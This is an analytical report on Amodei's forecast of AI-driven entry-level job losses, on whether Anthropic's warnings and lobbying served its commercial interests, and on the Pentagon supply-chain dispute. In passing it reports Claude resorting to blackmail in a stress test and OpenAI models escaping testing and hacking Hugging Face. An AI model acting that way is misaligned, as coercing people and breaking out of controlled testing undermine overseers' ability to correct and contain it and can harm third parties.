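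Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by how much AI could speed up their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had about 89 at the end and the others had about 110. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, the researchers describe young employment in exposed occupations as 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

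The gap came from employers hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations, which is the mechanism Amodei described. Young workers already in those occupations did not lose their jobs more often than before, and they left less often.

Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell most in occupations where people used Claude to do tasks for them. Where people mainly used it as an aid, the researchers found no such decline, and employment of workers over 40 tended to grow slightly faster. Amodei's and Huang's accounts may therefore each describe part of the economy, with AI replacing some beginners and making some experienced people more useful.

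However, 19% is far from half. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months. At that pace, it will reach about 36% in May 2030. It would have to grow almost twice as fast to reach 50% by then. The measure also favors Amodei's forecast, because it compares beginners in exposed occupations with their peers in other jobs. Employment among beginners in exposed occupations actually fell by 11%.

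Other researchers have found signs of the same change. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Tucker at the US Census Bureau, who found in government records that entry into early-career jobs had fallen. They also cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees, which, if it holds up, would mean that AI's effects now extend beyond hiring.

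*Payrolls to Prompts* (February 2026), by Stevens, found that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of spending on labour with about three cents of spending on AI. This is direct evidence of substitution, and the savings are large enough to tempt other firms. But Stevens cautions that total demand for labour could still rise, for instance if companies need more people to install and maintain AI systems. A company might also spend its savings on hiring elsewhere, as Huang expects.

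### How much of this is AI?

Several other things happened to young office workers at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and companies that stop expanding hire fewer beginners. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work may have made juniors harder to train, and pandemic school closures may have left some graduates less prepared.

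Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adjusting for each one. Without any adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates changed the figure only to 17.8. One reason is that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates include construction, where AI exposure is low. The adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mainly in industries that produce goods, so it may understate the effect of higher rates on office jobs. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also made little difference.

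Adjusting for education made the biggest difference, cutting the gap to about 9 points. If demand for graduates fell for reasons unrelated to AI, AI explains at most about half of the original gap. But graduates may be struggling because of AI, since language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. In that case, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. Adjusting for interest rates, education and remote work together left a gap of 8 points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

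Some of the decline also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, because people could do them from home, and then lost ground. By November 2022 they had returned to roughly their relative position of 2018 and 2019. Young employment in them then fell by another 17 or 18 points relative to the least exposed occupations. This timing counts against the pandemic boom and interest rates as full explanations, because the gap kept widening after these occupations had returned to their earlier position and after rates had begun to fall. Remote work is harder to rule out because the evidence conflicts. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that accounting for it greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it made little difference in the payroll data.

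ADP's payroll data also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large Census survey, and the 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. The two sources differed mainly in education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services they nearly matched, at 23 and 21 points. Those are the industries Amodei was talking about, so the discrepancy weakens his forecast less than the national figures suggest.

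McCrory accepts that hiring of young people has weakened in jobs exposed to AI. But *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), Peregian Digital Hub's summary of his essay, reports that he finds AI's effect hard to separate from those of the post-pandemic slowdown, tighter monetary policy and remote work. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* adds that young workers have a problem whatever the cause, because a degree protects them from unemployment less than it used to.

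### Why the studies can all be right

The same change can look dramatic in one statistic and be invisible in another. For example, a hypothetical company employs 1,000 analysts, 80 of them juniors aged 25 or under. Each year 30 juniors turn 26, 30 experienced analysts leave, and the company hires 30 new juniors. Then it adopts AI and hires only 20 juniors a year.

After two years the company has 60 juniors, a fall of 25%. A study of young workers' employment would show a serious decline. But the company still has 920 experienced analysts, so its total staff has fallen by only 2%, and a study of the occupational mix would show almost no change. It has laid off nobody, so it adds nothing to Goldman's count.

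The 20 people it didn't hire may not show up in McCrory's comparison either. Some take jobs elsewhere, perhaps worse ones, and some go back to university. Others are unemployed, but the household survey classifies unemployed people by their previous occupation, and first-time job seekers don't have one. Massenkoff and McCrory recognized this problem, so they studied new hires as well as unemployment.

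The official unemployment rate for graduates was only 2.6% in October 2026, but it similarly leaves out most people who have just finished college, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it for people aged 25 and over.

Beginners are also too few to move the national unemployment rate much. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022. If the whole country resembled the sample, at most about 2 million young people would be missing from those occupations. Even if all of them were unemployed, the national rate would be about one percentage point higher. To push unemployment to 10%, AI would have to displace many experienced workers too.

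There are a few early signs that the forecast is coming true. Goldman found that industries that used more AI had higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker job growth. In August 2026 its economists considered the effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but by late October a Goldman memo described effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services as well (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports another Goldman analysis, which found that among people who had lost their jobs, workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest and took about five weeks longer to find a new one. This is compatible with the Stanford finding that experienced workers' employment has held up, because few of them have been losing their jobs.

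### A slow decline or a sudden one

Most economists' forecasts of job loss are well below Amodei's, but not all of them are small. Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace about one in 11 workers. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that most of the layoffs will probably come during a recession, because companies have usually delayed automation layoffs until downturns.

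One in 11 of the roughly 164 million people with jobs is about 15 million, which sounds like Amodei's forecast. Whether unemployment would get close to the rate he predicted depends on how quickly those people lose their jobs. If AI displaced them evenly over ten years and each took six months to find other work, about 750,000 would be unemployed because of AI at any one time, adding only 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If they all lost their jobs in one year and found nothing else, the rate would rise from 4% to almost 13%. Amodei's case therefore depends on the speed he emphasizes, because AI could replace as many workers more slowly without causing mass unemployment.

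Goldman doesn't expect sudden job losses soon. Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* quotes its outlook that a weak but stable job market, with little hiring and little firing, will last through 2027, and that AI displacement will have "a larger impact in subsequent years". Another year of few layoffs would therefore be weak evidence about who is right, because economists who expect substantial displacement predict it too.

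The government's projections are milder. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every 10 percentage points of a job's tasks that Claude covers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the job's employment growth from 2024 to 2034 to be 0.6 points lower. For programmers, the most exposed occupation, this implies about 4.5 points less growth. But Massenkoff and McCrory also note that such projections have historically been little better than extending past trends, and extending past trends would miss a sudden change in technology.

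AI's effect on jobs could still change a lot, since about 25% of US workplaces used AI in late 2026, according to Census Bureau figures that Goldman cites. A shortage of experienced workers should eventually make employers train beginners again, but it will take time to appear, because a person whom nobody hired at 22 in 2024 would only be 28 in 2030.

### What would favour Amodei or Huang

Some results before 2030 would still help test the forecast. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* regularly updates the payroll figures by age and AI exposure, and anyone can repeat the household-survey comparison. The thresholds below are based on the size and pace of the predicted job losses.

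| Date | Result that would favour Amodei | Result that would favour Huang |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | Unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers rises to about 6% while other workers' rate hardly moves | No relative rise, as McCrory expects |
| June 2028 | The shortfall in young workers' employment reaches about 35% | The shortfall shrinks because hiring in exposed occupations recovers |
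| The next recession | Exposed occupations lose the most jobs and don't regain them when the economy recovers | Hiring in exposed occupations recovers with the rest of the economy |
| May 2030 | Unemployment is at least 10%, mainly because of losses in exposed occupations, and about half of entry-level office jobs are gone | Exposed occupations employ more people than in 2025, including beginners |

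The shortfall would reach the 35% threshold in June 2028 if it grew steadily from 19% to 50% by May 2030. At its recent pace, it would be about 28% in June 2028. A result between those figures would mean beginners' prospects were still worsening, but more slowly than Amodei forecast.

The unemployment rate alone can't show who is right. It reached 10% in 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI, and a financial crisis could push it that high again in 2029. Low unemployment wouldn't fully prove Huang right either, because he argued that more productive companies hire more people. The evidence for that is mixed. In the Stanford sample, total employment grew by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, but only by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. More recently, professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, added 269,000 jobs in the year to October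 2026. The information industry, which includes software publishing, lost jobs in each of the three months to October.

If recent trends continue, Amodei and Huang will both be partly wrong in 2030. Unemployment will be far below 10%, and companies will employ many more experienced office workers than Amodei's warning implied. But Huang's reassurances will have been little use to young people in exposed occupations, whose employment will be about a third lower than if it had kept pace with other work.

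## Did the warnings serve Anthropic's interests?

The warnings partly served Anthropic's interests, though not in the way Sacks described. SB 53, the California law Anthropic endorsed in 2025, barely affects start-ups, so it would be a poor way to hinder them. It also places little burden on Anthropic, so the endorsement is weak evidence of good faith. The rules Anthropic proposed in 2026 would burden it far more, but they would also burden developers of free models that compete with Claude.

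Sacks's charge of regulatory capture fits the warnings about catastrophe better than the job forecast. SB 53 doesn't deal with unemployment, and better data on hiring or a tax on all AI companies would give Anthropic no obvious advantage over its rivals. The job forecast is more open to a different charge, that frightening people about AI is a way of advertising it.

### What to look for

A company that uses fear to get favourable rules would likely ask for rules that hurt small competitors, such as low size thresholds, a licence that every developer needs, or technical standards that rivals can't meet. It would likely lose interest in a rule that cost it more than it cost them. Leaders who believe their own warnings would likely have given them before they had a product to protect, and would support some rules that cost their company money.

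Some evidence will fit both explanations, because Anthropic's leaders can mean what they say and still gain from a rule.

The warnings about dangerous AI are older than Anthropic. Amodei and Clark described the boat-racing program in 2016, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no products to sell, and Amodei was the lead author of a well-known paper on AI accidents that year. This is good evidence that they believed in the danger, although they could still have found a profitable use for that belief later. There is no similar evidence for the job forecast, because Anthropic was already selling AI to employers when Amodei made it.

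### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its peak speed would need roughly 70 million hours to perform that many operations, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. The law is very unlikely to cover a start-up with sales of a few million dollars.

The law then places many more duties on frontier developers whose revenue, counting affiliated companies, was more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. MultiState (2025) gives OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of the developers the law targets. The table is based on the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

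| Duty | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
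| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No | Yes |
| Pay fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

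For a large developer, most of the work is in the safety framework, which must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release them. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of this. A company can comply easily by publishing a modest framework, while one that makes detailed promises can be fined for breaking them.

OpenAI has already faced this problem. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control.

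Anthropic publishes long safety documents, which exposes it to the same kind of complaint. But the possible fine is small compared with its revenue, which by August 2026 was running at $65 billion a year, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

### What supporting SB 53 cost Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) said in its endorsement that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other leading developers already followed. It wanted a "level playing field" because, without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure. This is a legitimate reason for regulation but also a commercial one, since Anthropic had already paid for the safety work.

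Anthropic also endorsed the bill late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the concessions lawmakers had made to opponents. They had removed independent audits due to begin in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped protection for contractors who report dangers. Anthropic publicly endorsed this weaker bill on 8 September, three days after the latest amendments, though it may have helped in private earlier.

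Anthropic's response to SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, looks worse for the company. Anthropic sought to weaken the bill, which would have required outside audits and allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, rising to 30% for repeat offences. On a model that cost $500 million to train, a first fine could have reached $50 million. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so early rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. This is plausible, but a company trying to limit its costs could have made the same argument.

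The mild rules Anthropic got were typical. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that those matching existing industry practice became law, while the strictest failed.

The size threshold is strong evidence against Sacks's claim. Lawmakers raised it from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted more mid-sized companies and made no difference to Anthropic. A company trying to burden small rivals with paperwork would have wanted a lower threshold, or none.

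Some of the bill's opponents complained that it was too lenient on small companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that a small developer could also build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They wanted the law to focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They had a point about safety, but their version would have put more of the burden on the small companies Sacks said he was protecting.

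In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei overstated how much the law spares smaller companies, writing that SB 53 "completely" exempts those below the revenue threshold. A company that trains a frontier model and has less than $500 million in revenue must still publish basic facts, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. But the law's fines apply only to the larger companies, so his error makes little practical difference.

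### The stricter rules Anthropic wanted in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic asked the federal government for much stricter rules. Its proposed framework (Anthropic, 2026) would require developers to hire an independent evaluator to examine their most capable models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue. A government agency, perhaps acting through the courts, could stop a company from releasing further models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases could restrict models already in use.

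This is close to the licensing that critics had predicted. It would also cost Anthropic far more than SB 53 did, because AI companies depend on releasing new models quickly. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), explains that developers recover much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up. At Anthropic's August 2026 revenue rate, delaying a model that would raise revenue by 10% would cost the company about $125 million a week.

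By then the government had shown that it might use such powers against Anthropic. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* notes that in June the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most powerful models and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own. Anthropic wanted legal limits on this kind of intervention, including equal treatment of developers and quick review by judges. Such limits would protect Anthropic from an unfriendly White House, but they would protect its competitors equally.

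The Washington Examiner opinion piece argued that only rich companies such as Anthropic could afford independent testing. But the framework covers a developer only if it trains models above a computing threshold and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that spends that much on research can pay an evaluator.

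The spending test would, however, cover a well-funded newcomer that has few customers and therefore escapes most of SB 53. Such a company is a much greater competitive threat to Anthropic than a small start-up is. Covering it makes sense for safety, because a model can be dangerous before it brings in any revenue, but the extra delay could hurt a company that is trying to catch up.

The same opinion piece made a stronger argument about open models. Anthropic can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but a developer that lets people download a model can't get the copies back. If an agency might later order restrictions, open release becomes riskier, while Anthropic keeps selling access to Claude. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that open and Chinese competitors are only months behind and give away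 the kind of model these companies sell. Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial reason to want open models regulated.

In July Anthropic also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of another developer's model. Anthropic presented this mainly as a way to slow China down. A crackdown would also protect Anthropic from competitors who copy Claude's abilities cheaply.

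Amodei answered in his August post that the most capable models should face the hardest tests, so that weaker ones, including open models, would have an advantage. That would help open developers while their models stayed behind, but they would face tests too once they came close to the best closed models, which is when they would most threaten Anthropic's sales.

Big rivals would at least be able to comply. OpenAI's own federal blueprint also asked for outside audits and tests for severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint rely on test methods that do not yet exist. Anthropic's plan has the same weakness, as Anthropic acknowledges in it that there is no mature system of independent evaluators. Someone will have to write the standards, and the large developers have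 the most expertise, so even a rule that looks fair when Congress passes it could later lead to regulatory capture.

Anthropic had long preferred a single federal standard, which would save it money, to separate state laws. It again asked for federal rules "to ensure consistency across the country" in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, published in December 2025 to set out its plan for complying with SB 53. By June 2026 it wanted Congress to override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the toughest measures in its own framework, and only on the subjects those rules covered. It also said that complying with the federal rules should not shield a company from lawsuits under state law, a protection that a company concerned only with costs would have wanted.

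Its leaders' support for taxing AI companies, such as the token tax, is weaker evidence of sincerity, because supporting a distant tax costs nothing.

### Money for elections

Anthropic and its opponents both paid for political campaigns in 2026. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms. The total includes money from both sides.

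The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in OpenAI, including a16z. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Public First, a rival network that favours tighter regulation, started a few months later.

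Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, describes the group as favouring AI safeguards. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the money went to Public First, and Anthropic gave millions more to a linked nonprofit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The condition is weaker than it seems, because funding the nonprofit's other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

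The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the contest over one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores. As a New York legislator, Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law similar to SB 53, and Leading the Future opposed him. Anthropic's opponents spent heavily against a politician whose law was aimed at large developers, so protecting start-ups can't have been their only concern.

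Anthropic's donations show that it wanted particular laws enough to spend money on getting them passed, as both explanations predict. But the donations undermine any suggestion that it was only informing the public, because from 2026 it was issuing warnings while also funding one side of a political fight over regulation.

### Is fear a form of marketing?

Calling a product dangerous can make it sound powerful. The job forecast has this effect because employers can read it as a claim that AI may soon do the work of half their junior office staff. If AI replaced 5 million workers who earn $60,000 a year, employers would save $300 billion a year in wages, and AI companies could hope to collect part of it. Whatever Amodei intended, that prospect can appeal to investors.

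Anthropic published warnings about its models' hacking ability and about their misbehavior. A warning about hacking ability can attract customers, since a security team may well want a model that is good at finding software flaws. Warnings about misbehavior are harder to explain as advertising, because few companies want an assistant that resorts to blackmail, as Claude did in Anthropic's stress test.

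In 2026 Sacks also claimed that Anthropic times its alarming findings to its product releases. The findings and releases often do come close together. Axios published the job forecast within days of the release of Claude 4, and the report on the blackmail test came out with those models.

But developers normally publish a model's test results when they release it, and since January 2026 SB 53 has required large developers to publish their risk assessments no later than release. Customers would have more reason to complain if developers published bad results months later. Interviews and essays are better evidence of deliberate timing, because executives can choose when they appear. But if a company releases a model every two months, about a quarter of all days fall within two weeks after a release. Sacks would need to show that more than a quarter of the warnings came in those periods.

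There is little public evidence that the warnings raised sales. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in August, partly because of strong demand for its coding tools. In May investors valued the company at $965 billion. Anthropic was warning the public throughout this growth, but its products were also improving quickly, so these figures can't be used to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of better products.

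Some critics think the warnings are bad for business. Kahn reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for feeding public hostility to AI, which had made data centers harder to build, and asked him to present a more positive image. Fear might impress a company's board and anger people who live near data centers, so Baker and those who call fear a sales tactic could both be right. But any extra sales would then have to be weighed against the warnings' commercial cost.

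Amodei replied that the public's view came mainly from a "crisis of trust" that went back decades. In the part of his post that Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) reproduces, he wrote that curing cancer would fix it but a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not. This answers Baker but somewhat weakens Amodei's own case for speaking out, because if his warnings have had little effect on what people think about AI, they have also done less to prepare them.

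### What the critics stood to gain

Anthropic's critics had interests of their own. Nvidia sells more chips when rules are light and more companies can afford to compete, and it also has an interest in exports to China. Venture investors gain when their start-ups spend less on lawyers. Those who also own part of OpenAI gain when the largest developers face fewer rules, though they usually talk about the effect of rules on start-ups.

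The tests for Anthropic's sincerity also apply to its critics. Those who mainly want to protect start-ups should be comfortable with a law that exempts start-ups from nearly everything. Sacks partly passes this test because he praised SB 53 as a possible national model a week before he attacked Anthropic. Leading the Future does worse because of its campaign against Bores. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Meta also opposed the RAISE Act, through affiliated trade groups. The institute campaigns for AI safety and supported SB 53, so it is not a neutral observer.

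Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, after the company's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI may have become more worried, or it may have wanted to repair its reputation. Outsiders can't judge its motives any more easily than Anthropic's.

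### What would settle the question

Internal documents would be the best evidence of motive. Emails about how Anthropic chose its proposed thresholds, or why it gave an interview in a particular week, could show whether its staff discussed safety, competitors or sales. A lawsuit or a congressional inquiry might make such documents public.

Anthropic's lobbying on a real federal bill would also help show whether its warnings were self-interested. If Congress considers fines that grow with revenue and a power to block model releases, Anthropic could fight to keep those provisions or quietly ask for exemptions. Its choice would be most informative just after the government had delayed one of Anthropic's models.

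The effect on competitors is a separate matter and easier to measure. If SB 53 protects large companies, it will probably lead fewer newcomers to train frontier models after January 2026 than before, and lead some to deliberately stay just below the computing or revenue threshold. Rising chip prices could also keep newcomers out, so the comparison would have to include countries without such a law.

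An experiment could test whether warnings about AI help sell it. Researchers could show several hundred corporate buyers the same description of an AI product, adding a warning about job losses for some and a report of misbehaviour for others. If the warnings made buyers willing to pay more, that would give some support to the charge that Anthropic's warnings were marketing, although its leaders might still believe what they said.

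## What did the warnings cost Anthropic, and were they the cause?

The warnings about jobs and catastrophe did Anthropic little measurable harm. Its most serious political loss was the supply-chain risk designation of March 2026, which barred Claude from Pentagon work. The designation followed Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Amodei's public defence of that refusal. A federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech. An appeals court in Washington then upheld the Pentagon's decision under a different law.

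Executives' candor about weapons and surveillance therefore probably made a contract dispute more expensive, but the job forecast seems to have played no part.

The table lists the events that could count as political harm to Anthropic. Pete Hegseth runs the Pentagon as Secretary of War, and Bernie Moreno is a Republican senator from Ohio.

| Date | Event | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering | No known loss of business |
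| 27 February 2026 | Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth bars military contractors from dealing with Anthropic | Agencies cut off Claude, until a judge blocked both orders on 26 March |
| 3 March 2026 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Anthropic loses its Pentagon work |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department puts export controls on Anthropic's models | No longer in force by late October |
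| September 2026 | Trump mocks Amodei as a "perfect little angel" | No known loss of business |
| 5 October 2026 | Moreno calls Amodei's statements "panic-inducing" | No known loss of business |

### More government work in 2025

Anthropic's business with the government grew in the months after the job forecast. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the dates, which neither side disputes. In June 2025 officials cleared Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified government work. In July, the month the Senate struck down the moratorium Amodei had opposed, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic its two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of government.

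Approvals like these take a long time, so officials may have started on some of them before May. The vetting for Anthropic's Top Secret clearance alone took 18 months. But the White House could have stopped the approvals. In February 2026, agencies began cutting off Claude the day Trump told them to.

Sacks's posts in October 2025 didn't end the relationship either. That autumn the Pentagon was discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Anthropic did lose goodwill and some access in 2025. Amodei was missing from White House technology events, and by September the company's limits on using Claude for surveillance had caused friction over work for the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration police. But Amodei was still able to meet administration officials and several senators in December to try to improve relations.

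### How a contract dispute became a blacklisting

Anthropic had always restricted what the military could do with Claude, but less than it restricted other customers. By January 2026 its terms allowed the Pentagon's suppliers to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. In the GenAI.mil talks the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

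Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for use in combat without human control, given how serious a mistake could be. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The Pentagon's position was reasonable too. A government that buys a tool normally decides how to use it within the law, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to consult a supplier. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call to ask for exceptions, which he took as claiming the right to approve military decisions. But Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* pointed out that almost no federal law governs military AI, so "all lawful uses" permits nearly anything. According to the same column, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI had reportedly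 agreed to the phrase.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since Claude can't be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

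Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that some uses were beyond what the technology could "safely and reliably do", and that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next afternoon Trump posted that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Just over an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and said that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

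### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic, so two courts have ruled on the designation. A 2010 law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Congress passed it out of concern that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Challenges under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

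On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic in the case about the 2010 law. To win its free-speech claim, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it had said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in that response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same thing even if Anthropic had kept quiet.

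Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. The only risk analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown because it insisted on its limits, wanted an approval role in operations, and was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Retaliation is much easier to prove when the official recommending a penalty lists the target's public statements among the reasons.

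The memo's technical argument did not hold up in the lawsuit. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version first. The government offered no evidence against this, arguing instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model and that the government no longer trusted the company. Lin found this position hard to reconcile with an email Michael had sent on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also noted news reports that in April the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

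The government's lawyers argued that Amodei had spoken about the dangers of AI for years, that the government acted only after Anthropic refused its terms, and that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected the claim about a quiet refusal because the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had praised Claude and nobody had raised a supply-chain risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation after newspapers had reported the dispute. But nothing in Lin's reasoning contradicts the lawyers' point that the government had not punished Anthropic for the earlier warnings, including those from 2025.

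On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk. The majority also held that Hegseth had not exceeded his constitutional authority, according to the summary in Clearinghouse's court case database, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So the two courts disagree about more than the wording of two statutes.

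Katsas and Rao had raised their concerns at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao as calling it a "fundamental black box". That is true of every advanced language model, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon should trust Anthropic less than OpenAI. But Anthropic was badly placed to object, because its leaders had spent years telling people that nobody fully understands these systems. Those general warnings may have hurt the company by making the Pentagon's argument easier to believe, though the judges could have heard the same thing from most AI researchers.

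Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, gave the best short version of the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that the Pentagon can't depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. This is a good reason to stop buying Claude for important systems, but it doesn't justify banning Claude at agencies with no military role or banning private deals between Anthropic and companies that sell to the army.

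Critics of the appeals ruling objected mainly to how widely it could apply. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, said in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left all contractors less certain about what could count as a supply-chain risk.

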